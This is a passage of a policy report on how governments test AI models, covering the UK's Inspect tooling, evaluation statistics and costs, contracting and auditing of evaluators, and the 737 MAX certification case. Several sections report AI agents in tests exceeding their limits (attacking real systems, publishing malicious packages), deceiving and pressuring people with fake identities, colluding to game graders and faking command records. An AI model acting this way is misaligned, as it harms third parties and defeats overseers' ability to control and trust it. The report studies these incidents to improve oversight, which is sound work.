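The best argument for using the laboratories anyway is that nobody else can do some of the work. A university team without access to weapons secrets, even if it is independent, cannot test an AI model for nuclear risks better than an NNSA team that has that access and a conflict of interest. Weapons scientists are also paid by a government contractor and can spend their whole careers without working for an AI developer. The NNSA has its own leadership within the department, separate from Gil's science office,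 which gives it some protection from the mission's priorities. Laboratory researchers who use frontier models for difficult scientific work will also learn things about elicitation that they could not learn from occasional tests.

This argument is convincing for a narrow question, such as whether a model's answer contains dangerous weapons information, but less so for a broad judgement about whether a developer has made its model safe. A broad judgement leaves a tester more room to judge a partner leniently, and secrecy would make this harder for outsiders to notice. The separation inside the department is also incomplete, because two NNSA laboratories, Los Alamos and Livermore, help test models and also use them.

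Congress addressed a similar problem in 1974, when it took nuclear regulation away from the Atomic Energy Commission, which also promoted nuclear power and developed weapons. The Energy Department eventually inherited the promotional and weapons work. Under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, the department would oversee AI developers while also promoting the use of their models.

It would be safer for the laboratories to judge only weapons questions and for a body outside the Energy Department to make the overall assessment. CAISI could make that assessment through TRAINS, but it would need more authority and more independence from the White House. Congress could also fund the laboratories' testing separately, so that a developer that disliked a result could not threaten the testers' budget by withdrawing its credits. Evaluators should not negotiate partnerships with companies whose models they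 test. The government could publish how many models the evaluators tested and how many raised concerns without revealing weapons information.

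## Shared testing software: the UK's Inspect framework

A government that tests AI models needs software to run the tests, and AISI has published much of its own for free. Its main framework, Inspect, sends tasks to a model, gives the model tools, marks the results and keeps a record. Another government can use Inspect without hiring engineers to build something similar. It still needs staff who can run the tests safely, which even AISI struggled to do during a cyber evaluation in July 2026.

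### How one question passes through Inspect

Testers write an Inspect evaluation as a short program called a task, which combines a dataset, a solver and a scorer. The dataset holds the questions, each with a target answer or a marking guide. The solver produces an answer, using either a single prompt or an agent that uses tools over many steps. The scorer marks the result.

The introductory guide, AISI's *Inspect*, uses a test of whether a model can keep track of what different people know. In one item, Hannah and Noah are on a patio with a sweater in a bucket. Noah leaves, and Hannah moves the sweater to the pantry. The question is where Hannah will look for it, and the target answer is "pantry". Inspect handles the item in four steps:

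1. It takes the question from the dataset and passes it to the solver.
2. The solver asks the model to reason step by step, collects its answer, and then has it criticise and improve that answer.
3. The scorer gives the final answer and the target to a grading model, which decides whether they match. A simple text comparison might mishandle an answer such as "not the bucket, because she moved it".
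4. Inspect saves the exchange and the mark in a log, which testers can read in a browser.

Agent tasks also need a sandbox, because the model runs commands on a computer. AISI's *Tasks* shows a hacking challenge in which the model can use a command line and run Python code, with a limit of 180 seconds on each command. The commands run inside Docker, a program that separates them from the rest of the machine. The scorer then checks whether the answer contains the hidden text the model had to find. Testers can limit each attempt's messages, time, cost and tokens, which are the word fragments that models read and write.

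Testers can change the solver without changing the rest of the task. They might first run the hacking challenge with a basic agent, then with one that can try several answers. If the second agent scores much higher, the first result understated the model's ability. Inspect can also give the same computing task to a person, which helps testers compare models with human experts.

The log makes tests easier to repeat. A tester can export the settings from an old log and run the same evaluation on a new model. If the scoring is faulty, the tester can apply a new scorer to the saved answers without paying to run the model again.

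### Who built Inspect and who uses it

J.J. Allaire created Inspect as an engineer at AISI. According to Allaire's *Case Study* (2024), he had previously worked on RStudio and Quarto, open-source programs for data analysis and technical publishing. Inspect shows that a government can get important testing work from software engineers whose experience comes from outside AI companies.

AISI released Inspect to the public on 10 May 2024. The UK government's *AI Safety Institute releases new AI safety evaluations platform* (2024) called it the first such platform from a state-backed body. Inspect has an MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and redistribute the code, including in commercial products.

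The best-documented users of Inspect are independent evaluators. AISI reported in June 2026 that Apollo Research tried Inspect for three months and then dropped its own framework, because Inspect had "features which would take us months to build ourselves". METR has built its cloud testing platform on Inspect and contributes to the code. More than 240 people have contributed to the main program, and a companion collection offers over 200 ready-made evaluations.

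There is less public evidence about governments' use of Inspect. AISI reports that other government institutions have adopted it but does not name them. *Our 2025 year in review* (2025), by AISI's then director, Beaumont, describes AISI's tools as the most widely used of any with government backing but gives no user numbers. Apollo and METR had experienced evaluators before they adopted Inspect, so their example shows that it saves experts time, but not how quickly a new government team could learn to use it well.

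### Scout and Transect

AISI usually reports the share of tasks an agent solved, but its *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* explains that an average can hide important details. Those details are in the transcripts, and AISI's evaluations produce thousands of them, each dozens of pages long.

Scout, an open-source companion to Inspect, helps testers read transcripts. They write "scanners" that search for something specific, such as a refusal or a sign of cheating. A scanner can use another AI model as the judge. AISI built Scout with Meridian Labs, an outside organisation that Allaire founded. NIST, the US standards agency, contributed lessons from its own research to a joint paper on transcript analysis and advised Scout's developers on features.

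In October 2026 AISI released Transect, which uses Scout to turn a long transcript into an interactive report. The report shows the agent's actions, token use and work with other agents on one timeline, with labels from a judge model. A reviewer can click from a label to the part of the transcript behind it to check the judge model's interpretation, which AISI's *Transect* (2026) warns can be wrong or misleading.

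Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) tried Transect on an evaluation in which agents did AI research and produced almost 13 million tokens. One person would need about 650 hours to read that much, assuming three-quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute. The report showed that the agents spent most of their effort on practical work and writing the paper, with little sign of a sustained period of forming hypotheses. A score for the finished paper would probably not have shown this.

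These tools save reading time, but an evaluator still has to decide what to look for. Pilditch and colleagues caution that analysts who use AI models to interpret transcripts face many choices, which can make the results hard to reproduce. Transect helps by keeping the definitions and settings in files that another team can reuse. An inexperienced team could still choose a poor definition of cheating and apply it consistently.

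### The Engineering Playbook

Inspect covers only part of what a testing body needs. Researchers also need somewhere to run untrusted code, a way to track what they send to developers' models, and computers for hosting open-weight models. Most teams build these from scratch and rarely write down how. In June 2026 AISI published its Engineering Playbook, based on two years of building its own systems. The Playbook has five parts, which AISI calls layers, and links to the code where AISI has released it.

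| Layer | What AISI shares | What another government must still provide |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluate | Inspect and methods for repeatable tests | Its own test questions and subject experts |
| Isolate | Ways to match the sandbox to the risk | Security staff to decide what each agent may reach |
| Connect | A way to audit and control the cost of calls to developers' models | Accounts with developers and access to unreleased models |
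| Run | A design for researchers' machines, data and computing | Hardware or a cloud contract |
| Scale | Methods for running the largest open-weight models on supercomputers | Time on a supercomputer |

The last column is an inference from what the Playbook offers. A small team could use only the parts it needs, and a larger one could copy the whole design. The Playbook also makes a new body less dependent on one or two engineers who know how everything works, because their replacements can read the same guide.

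### What a score of 30 out of 100 means

Suppose a model passes 30 of 100 independent tasks. The standard error is √(0.3 × 0.7 / 100), or about 4.6 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of about 9 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 21% to 39%.

Suppose another model passes 40 of 100 different tasks of the same kind. The standard error of the difference between the two models' scores is about 6.7 points, so the interval for the second model's lead runs from about −3 to +23 points. Because this interval includes zero, the second model may not be better. If both models attempt the same 100 tasks, testers can use the logs to compare them task by task, which often gives a more precise estimate.

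The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty from testing a limited sample of tasks, so it misses errors from weak elicitation, where the test setup keeps a model from showing its full ability. The Decoder reports that in AISI's research on computing budgets, models solved about 8% of cyber tasks only when they could use more than 10 million tokens. On a similar set of 100 tasks, a 10-million-token limit would turn about eight successes into failures. That error is almost as large as the 9-point margin, but Inspect would report the lower score without warning that the limit was too low.

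### What 500 agent runs might cost

The software is free, but each run costs money. The table estimates the cost of 500 runs, enough for five attempts at each of 100 tasks. It assumes an illustrative average price of $2 per million tokens, which is not any developer's list price. The cost of a real test would depend on the model. Developers usually charge more for text the model writes than for text it reads, and often give a discount for text it has recently processed.

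| Tokens per run | Total tokens | Illustrative cost of 500 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 500 million | $1,000 |
| 10 million | 5 billion | $10,000 |
| 50 million | 25 billion | $50,000 |
| 100 million | 50 billion | $100,000 |
| 1 billion | 500 billion | $1 million |

The first four rows are realistic for current tests. Some of AISI's cyber tasks needed 50 million tokens, and the newest models kept improving above 100 million. The last row suggests where costs may be heading, because AISI's researchers found that tasks which take a human expert a week use billions of tokens. Doubling the assumed price would double every figure in the last column.

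Actual tests can cost a similar amount. Chen, Rabanser and colleagues report in *Emerging trends in AI agent evaluation* that testing some agents on ExploitBench, a hacking benchmark, cost tens of thousands of dollars per agent, excluding engineers' time. One large test at $100,000 would cost less than a third of the $350,000 a year that the Institute for Progress estimates for an American technical post, but a body that tests many models could still spend more on computing than on staff.

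Testers can get more precise results from the same budget by choosing runs carefully. If a model passed 30% of 500 different tasks, with one attempt at each, the margin of error would fall to about 4 percentage points. Five attempts at each of 100 tasks would also take 500 runs, but would usually reduce the margin less. However, experts would have to write the 400 additional good tasks. AISI has also released optstop, a free tool that stops testing where a result is already precise and continues where it is uncertain.

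### What free software replaces

Inspect and its companion tools provide most of the basic engineering a new testing programme needs, including systems for connecting to models, running agents, marking answers and storing logs. A government can also use them to run well-known benchmarks almost immediately. A few software engineers and a statistician could test open-weight models with these tools, even if none of them had worked for an AI developer.

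Elicitation still takes skill. Inspect comes with ready-made agents and can run external ones such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. An evaluator has to choose among them, notice when an agent is stuck because of a poor prompt or a missing tool, and decide when further effort is unlikely to help.

The ready-made evaluations are useful for practice and for checking that a system works, but they are public, so a government still needs its own unpublished tests for dangerous abilities. It could run these tests in Inspect without sharing them, but writing them would take as much expert time as it would without Inspect.

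Free testing software also does not give a government the right to test unreleased models. According to the Financial Times, as reported in ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, Anthropic gave similar American organisations access to Mythos 5.1 before its launch on 1 September 2026, but not AISI. This was the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of its pre-release tests. Anthropic's reasons are unclear, but AISI did not lack testing software.

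Someone also has to judge what a score means outside the test. Chen and colleagues cite an earlier randomised trial by METR in which AI tools slowed software developers down, although most people expected the opposite. A good score on a coding benchmark would not have predicted that result. An official advising a minister needs to know which conclusions a test can support and has to take responsibility for the advice, which a program cannot do.

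Shared software helps independence because any government or critic can read the code that produced a score. But an error in Inspect could affect many evaluators at once, and two bodies that used the same faulty scorer might wrongly take their matching results as confirmation. For important findings, it would be sensible for the second body to write its own scorer.

### AISI's July 2026 incident

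Between 25 and 28 July 2026, AISI compared a new simulated network with an existing one by giving seven models a hacking challenge, which it ran 122 times in total. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project and used fake identities to pressure its maintainer. A human reviewer rejected the code. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, though some actions had limited effects outside the test.

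Mythos 5 acted outside its task in nine of its 43 runs (21%), compared with one of 35 for GPT-5.6 Sol. These rates are a poor guide to how the models would behave elsewhere, because the developers' cyber filters were off and the agents had open internet access, unlike when the public uses these models. One agent also left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used, so the runs were not independent, and the standard error formula would make the rates look more certain than they are.

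No agent escaped from its sandbox. AISI had chosen to give agents internet access so they could download tools, and had turned off the filters to see what the models could really do. These choices also gave the agents more ways to cause harm. AISI had accepted this risk with earlier models and did not reconsider it quickly enough as models improved.

Staff had also made mistakes setting up the test. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge without going beyond its task. AISI had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people or to use the internet only for certain purposes. Inspect lets testers require approval before an agent uses a tool, but someone has to foresee which actions will need it.

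General security monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test system on the morning of 28 July. The team began checking the agent's activity within minutes and stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. Over the next few days, staff reviewed every run using automated scans and expert reading. They also worked with GitHub, which hosted the project, to remove what the agents had left behind. AISI could respond this quickly because it had security staff, evaluators and people who could interpret transcripts. An agency that had only downloaded the software might not have noticed the problem until an outsider complained.

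AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations and resumed most of its testing about two months later. By then it had tightened controls on internet access, added live monitoring of evaluations, and changed how it designs tests and their environments. Several AISI teams worked on the changes with help from the National Cyber Security Centre, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). The new checks also cover whether an agent can solve a task the way its designers intended.

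AISI also studied why the model had behaved this way by recreating the test in simulation (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were part of the simulation but gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models produced similar results. An evaluator who read only Mythos 5's reasoning might have dismissed the behaviour as confusion about the test.

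In its account of that work, AISI (2026) argues that a test environment has to prevent harm even if the model misbehaves. A government with a small team could begin with written questions, which need no internet access or command line, and then move to agents in fully offline sandboxes. It should wait to test agents on the live internet until it has staff who can watch the runs and stop them.

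## Contracting independent evaluators

A government that cannot staff a whole testing body can pay outside organisations to test models, as the EU's AI Office is doing. More often, though, the developer invites the tester and sets the terms. Some lawmakers want to require developers to hire a government-approved auditor.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the evaluator | Who pays | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
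| The government buys the test | The government | Taxpayers | The EU AI Office's safety tender |
| The developer arranges the test | The developer | The developer, or donors to a non-profit evaluator | Irregular's cyber tests; METR's investigation at OpenAI |
| The law requires an audit | Usually the developer, from an approved list | The developer | The draft Great American AI Act |

### What the EU is buying for €9 million

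The European Commission can evaluate general-purpose models and require developers to reduce a risk or restrict a model. In its tender notice, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, it asks contractors for technical help with these tasks. The contracts are worth €9.08 million in six lots, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. Five of the lots cover particular risks, and the contractors' work includes workshops to model how each risk could arise.

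A forum post, *Your AI safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M*, gives the value of four of the six lots: €1.8 million for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, €2 million for cyberattacks, €1.8 million for loss of control and €1.2 million for harmful manipulation. That leaves about €2.3 million for the other two.

FAR.AI, a non-profit that does AI safety research, leads the group that won the first lot, with partners including SaferAI, GovAI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. The group will give the AI Office threat models, benchmarks and assessments of frontier models, according to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*. At least six organisations have to share the €1.8 million, which would pay for about five years of one specialist's time at the Institute for Progress's rate of $350,000 a year, if a euro is worth roughly a dollar.

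SecureBio had already won a contract for biological evaluations from CAISI, the American testing centre (SecureBio, 2026). Sharing a supplier makes good use of scarce biologists, but an error in SecureBio's methods could mislead both governments.

### Contracts, grants and bounties in Britain

AISI does much of its own testing and buys narrower help from outside. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Commissioned Review of AISI’s Risk Assessment Methodologies* records offers of about £64,000 for an outside review of how the institute assesses risk. That is cheap for a second opinion, and AISI has staff who can judge its quality.

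Britain also agreed to pay Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal, £720,000 to deliver the International AI Safety Report, a review of the science by experts from many countries. The notice, Find Tender's *International Resource* (2025), calls for an organisation that can find and recruit those experts, so the government was paying mainly for Mila's contacts.

Grants and bounties suit work that officials cannot specify in advance. AISI's Alignment Project opened in 2025 with £15 million for research into keeping AI systems under control, and the institute has offered bounties for new evaluations and agent software. Researchers propose their own methods, so AISI only has to judge which ideas are good.

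### METR's six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. OpenAI let the non-profit evaluator METR investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack.

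OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark that requires an agent to break into a program through one specified weakness. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs cannot be broken into that way. Agents given impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and found that they could leave messages for one another in a shared store of software packages. Within hours they worked out how to generate the secret text that would earn a pass.

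The agents did not simply submit that text, because they assumed in their reasoning that an automated grader would read their transcripts and check how they had obtained it. OpenAI had not set up such a check. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. About 7% of the transcripts METR reviewed also contained faked records of commands, all of them small experiments.

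Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another non-profit, did the investigation in six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' unedited reasoning, and they spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. METR took no fee but used about $400,000 of free model credits. That is more than the estimated annual cost of an American technical post, so a government paying full price would need a large computing budget even for a short investigation.

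METR got better evidence by questioning what OpenAI had given it. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out the gaps, OpenAI invited the team back and supplied 1,196 transcripts from a simpler, broader search. METR then chose 100 messages at random, tried to trace each to its author, and estimated that the agents in its transcripts had written well over 95% of the relevant messages. This check was useful, although it relied on messages that OpenAI had also supplied.

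The team still could not investigate everything. It had no access to the internal model behind about 95% of the agents in the attack. It also relied heavily on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, many of which ran to millions of tokens. Sol made mistakes that the team did not notice for some time. Sol was also the model behind the other 5% of the agents, and METR could not rule out that it had misled the investigators.

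OpenAI set the dates that METR could investigate, and the two agreed on seven questions. The questions left out how training had produced the behaviour, whether OpenAI's safeguards worked and whether its planned fixes would help. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had argued for investigating such root causes, which could take weeks or months. METR's report therefore explains what the agents did much better than it explains why OpenAI's training produced agents that would do it.

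OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report. METR says that, except where it notes otherwise, OpenAI cut nothing important to METR's conclusions. But METR also says it worried that developers might stop inviting investigators, and that this affected its judgement in drafting and editing, though it stands by its findings. A government that relies on invited evaluators should expect this pressure even when no payment is involved.

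A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, blamed OpenAI's terms, not METR. The commenter wanted developers to grant the kind of access the US National Transportation Safety Board has after a crash, and suggested requiring it by law for serious incidents. A legal right of access might solve the problems of scope and redaction, which better investigators could not have solved.

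METR has also criticised a developer that gave it access to internal information. In November 2026 it published a review based on about 11 weeks of Anthropic's internal data and staff interviews. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. It also said that Anthropic's public risk report understated the acceleration.

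Anthropic's redactions kept METR from publishing more detailed estimates. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could help others speed up (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). A government could still check the work by having cleared staff read the unredacted version.

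### How Irregular's tests reached real companies

Irregular, an Israeli security company, tests unreleased models for developers. In 2026, models from four of its customers broke into real systems during tests that should have had no internet connection.

| Developer | When the public learned | What its models broke into |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 30 July | Systems at three organisations |
| OpenAI | 4 August | A real website |
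| Meta | By 7 August | A third-party service |
| Google | 18 September | Three company systems |

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives the fullest account. Anthropic's staff told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but Irregular's machines were online. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target. It took passwords and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. Its reasoning shows that it eventually recognised the company as real, but it continued the attack.

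In a separate test, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry, and 15 real systems ran it within about an hour. A third model, which Anthropic uses for internal research, scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after identifying the target as real.

The parties broadly agree on the cause but describe it differently. Anthropic blames a misunderstanding with Irregular and says both sides could have tested the internet connection beforehand and watched the logs as the tests ran. OpenAI (2026) calls it a misconfiguration in Irregular's test environment. In Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’*, Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, blames human error and time pressure. The company usually has only 48 to 72 hours for a round of tests, according to Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*.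 Its engineers had checked whether the fictional company's name was in use but missed a little-known website.

The extent of the problem is less clear. Irregular says all the disclosures concern one underlying issue from a single test scenario, but Anthropic describes three incidents in three different scenarios. The incidents may share a cause, since the machines were online each time, but a matching company name explains only one of them. According to The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, Irregular's account did not give a total number of incidents, and security experts complained that it left important questions unanswered.

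News of the breaches also came out slowly. Anthropic's earliest incident dates from April, but the company found it only in July, when the Hugging Face attack prompted a review of old tests. Irregular told the affected developers in late July, but Google's case did not become public for another seven weeks, according to *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026). Constantin argues that the incidents stem from one faulty test environment, not four separate breakouts, and so are about managing suppliers rather than what models can do.

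In-house testing does not prevent such failures, as AISI's own incident that July shows. But AISI caught its problem within days, while Irregular and Anthropic missed theirs for months.

### Supervising a contractor

Checking a small sample of transcripts would probably not have caught the problem. Anthropic found six bad runs among the 141,006 it reviewed. A reviewer who read a random 1% of them would have had about a 6% chance (1 − 0.99⁶) of seeing at least one of the six. Irregular adds that the behaviour often began hundreds of steps into a run, and that ordinary security software is little help because it flags the attacks a model is supposed to make.

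A government contract should require someone other than the engineers who built the test to confirm that the machines are offline before testing begins, and to repeat the check whenever the setup changes. If a test needs the internet, the contract should specify which sites the model may reach, who will watch the runs and who can stop them. After the incidents, Irregular cut off internet access for all the models it tests, according to an unnamed source in Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026).

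The contract should also set a deadline for reporting incidents to the government and anyone harmed. The two affected organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed the break-ins, so they could not protect themselves until someone told them. The government should have the right to see the raw logs, because the contractor's summary may leave out something embarrassing.

A later case suggests that the problem is wider than one company. In October 2026, agents in a test by Trajectory Labs probed the live website of Epoch AI, a research organisation, and impersonated its staff. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* (2026) says the agents accessed no private data. According to *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator* (Neely, 2026), Trajectory had given the agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. When it redirected them to a copy of the site, they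 got back to the real one. Trajectory also reported a gap in oversight while a manager was on medical leave. Neely reports that Epoch wants evaluators to get consent before a test, monitor it closely and publish a full account afterwards.

### Does contracting avoid developer alumni?

Governments that contract evaluators may still rely on people who have worked for AI companies. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, used to work at OpenAI. METR began as a team at the Alignment Research Center, which Paul Christiano set up after leaving OpenAI and before joining the American testing centre. Irregular's founders have weaker links to developers. Lahav came from AI research at IBM, and his co-founder, Omer Nevo, worked in Google's research department, according to Globes' *Israeli AI testing startup makes CNBC headlines*.

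Other evaluators recruited more from universities. Marius Hobbhahn, who co-founded Apollo Research, came from a doctorate in machine learning, and SecureBio grew out of work by the MIT biologist Kevin Esvelt. A government that wants to avoid former employees of AI developers can therefore find suppliers, especially for biology, but it has to ask who will do the work. It should also ask whether those people still own shares in a former employer, since a supplier's employees may not have to make the disclosures required of officials.

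A supplier's current customers may matter more than where its founders used to work. Irregular had about 35 employees and a reported value of $450 million, and its business depends on developers giving it early access to their models. If a government hired Irregular to test one of those models, the company would be judging a customer's product. The government would have little way to tell whether Irregular had softened its findings to please the customer, though there is no sign that it has done so. METR is better protected because it refuses fees, but it still needs developers' goodwill and credits.

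### Does contracting save expertise?

A government that contracts evaluators doesn't have to hire every specialist itself. The EU can use SecureBio's biologists without giving them permanent jobs, and it can look for a different supplier when its needs change. This is most valuable for designing evaluations, where the skills are varied and a government may need each for only a few months.

The government still has to decide what to test, choose between bids and notice when a result is wrong. In the Irregular incidents, even Anthropic, which trains frontier models and runs its own cyber tests, did not notice that its contractor's machines were online. A ministry with no evaluators of its own would be less likely to notice such a problem, and could easily accept a low score without asking how hard the contractor had tried to raise it.

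A small buying team would probably need at least someone who has run evaluations to write the specification and question how the contractor elicited the model's capabilities, a security engineer to inspect the test environment, and a statistician to judge the results. None of them needs to have worked for an AI developer. The team could also plant a known fault in a practice test and see whether the contractor finds it. At the $350,000 rate, three people would cost about $1.05 million a year, not including the tests themselves.

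Investigations are harder to buy in advance, because nobody knows what kind of incident will happen. METR and OpenAI agreed on terms 16 days after the last major activity in the attack. A government could shorten that delay by keeping an evaluator on a standing contract, with clearances and conflict checks completed, but the evaluator would still need access to the developer's records.

### Audits that the law requires

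A legal duty to hire an auditor would stop developers from refusing outside testing. The draft Great American AI Act would create such a duty. CAISSI would need enough expertise to decide which auditors to license and when to revoke a licence, but it could leave most of the testing to them. The auditors would work for separate companies, whereas in some other arrangements a manufacturer's own employees certify its products.

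California lawmakers have tried other designs. An early version of SB 813 would have let state-approved private bodies certify developers and given certified developers some protection in lawsuits. This would have given developers a reason to accept audits, but an auditor's mistake could have weakened an injured person's claim. AB 1405 would have required auditors to register with the state before carrying out certain audits. Registration helps the public find out who is auditing, but it does not require developers to hire an auditor.

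Under all of these designs, an auditor could still depend on being rehired by the company it audits. A strict auditor might lose business to a lenient one, even if both had licences.

### A clearinghouse to separate auditors from their customers

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal body that would accredit auditors against minimum standards and assign them to audits, so a developer could not pick the auditor it expected to be most lenient. Developers that opted in would pay fees to help fund the system. The federation compares this with financial auditing, where accountants check public companies' books under a board that the government oversees.

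The federation argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent and reduced the influence of their expertise. It therefore wants Congress to give agencies a firm role in supervising private auditors. This might protect individual tests from political pressure, but a White House that could stop CAISSI from publishing its assessments might also pressure the clearinghouse.

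Neutral assignment addresses the payment conflict well, because an auditor could report bad news without losing its next job. It would work less well while qualified auditors are scarce. Four developers had used Irregular, so a clearinghouse might struggle to find a cyber specialist that did not already work for the company under audit. The clearinghouse could ban auditors from selling other services to developers, but it would then have to give them enough work to stay in business.

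A bigger weakness is that the fees are opt-in, so a developer with something to hide could stay out, and one that disliked its auditor could threaten to leave. Congress could prevent this by making the fee and the audit compulsory. It would also have to give auditors a right to the records they need and limit what developers can remove from the auditors' reports, since METR's difficulties at OpenAI and Anthropic came from restrictions on scope and publication, not from a fee.

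## Letting companies certify themselves: Boeing and the 737 MAX

A regulator that is short of experts can authorise some of a company's employees to decide, on the regulator's behalf, whether the company's products meet the rules. This is called delegated certification, and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long used it to approve aircraft. The FAA approved the Boeing 737 MAX this way, and two of these aircraft crashed within five months in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. AI developers also judge the safety of their own products, though no regulator has delegated that task to them.

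### How the FAA delegates its work

Some form of delegation has existed since the 1920s, and Congress has repeatedly expanded it since creating the FAA in 1958, according to the FAA's *Status of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2019). Under the present system, Organization Designation Authorization, which dates from 2005, the FAA authorises a company to set up a unit of employees who carry out some of the FAA's functions. Boeing pays the employees in its unit, but they legally represent the FAA when they do this work.

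In simplified form, the approval of a new design has four steps:

1. The FAA sets the safety standards. It has amended the rules for large aircraft more than 130 times since 1964, according to the Department of Transportation.
2. The manufacturer proposes how it will show that the design meets each standard, and the FAA decides which findings to delegate.
3. The manufacturer's engineers supply tests and analysis to the delegates, who judge whether the design complies.
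4. The FAA supervises the delegates, makes the remaining findings itself and issues a type certificate, which approves the design.

Each finished aircraft then needs an airworthiness certificate, which confirms that it matches the approved design and is safe to operate. The FAA can delegate this work too. The agency rejects the term "self-certification" because it keeps the authority to oversee the delegates.

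### The software behind the crashes

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and their size and position made the plane less stable in some conditions. To compensate, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that automatically pushed the nose down. MCAS relied on one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle at which the wing meets the air. If that sensor gave a false reading, MCAS could push the nose down when nothing was wrong.

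That happened on both flights, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which draws on the Indonesian and Ethiopian accident investigations. On Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times while the pilots fought it, and all 189 people on board died. On Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, MCAS activated four times in about six minutes, and all 157 died.

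The Lion Air aircraft had suffered the same fault the day before. An extra pilot in the cockpit recognised what was happening and told the crew to cut power to the part of the tail that MCAS was moving. The crew landed safely, but the captain did not record that step in the maintenance log. The next crew had no such help and, like most 737 MAX pilots, had never heard of MCAS.

### What Boeing's delegates knew

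The House committee obtained about 600,000 pages of records from Boeing, the FAA and others. The records show how information about MCAS reached Boeing's delegates without reaching the FAA.

| Date | What happened at Boeing | What the FAA knew |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | A test pilot in a simulator takes more than 10 seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation and finds the result "catastrophic" | The committee found no evidence that any of the four delegates who knew about the test told the FAA |
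| June 2013 | Employees plan to present MCAS as an addition to an existing system, to avoid extra certification work and pilot training; a delegate agrees | The committee found no evidence that the delegate told the FAA |
| 2015 and 2016 | A delegate asks whether MCAS is vulnerable to the failure of one sensor; concerns about repeated activation follow | The delegate who raised the 2016 concerns did not pass them on |
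| March 2016 | Managers approve a redesign that gives MCAS more power at low speed; hours later, Boeing asks to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual | Officials approve the removal without knowing about the redesign, and learn of it only after the Lion Air crash |
| March 2017 | Boeing gets approval for the first 737 MAX model | The FAA certifies it with MCAS still dependent on one sensor |

The committee could not tell whether Boeing had coordinated the redesign with its request to change the manual. But because of the timing, officials had a weaker version of the software in mind when they judged what pilots needed to know.

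Delegation put people who could spot safety problems in a position to do so. The first two safety issues that the FAA (2021) later listed for the aircraft were its use of a single sensor and MCAS's ability to repeat its commands. Boeing's delegates had raised both problems before certification, but they raised them inside the company.

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure accepts that some of the delegates' omissions broke no FAA regulation or guidance. The rules also did not require Boeing to share the simulator result, even though federal guidelines assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds.

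Delegates also had reasons to keep quiet. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of respondents said they had felt "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The FAA already knew that delegates could confuse their roles as Boeing employees and FAA representatives. Under a settlement that took effect in January 2016, Boeing paid $12 million over a series of safety and quality cases, and the two most senior people in its delegated unit had to stop advocating for the company.

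### Why the FAA missed the danger

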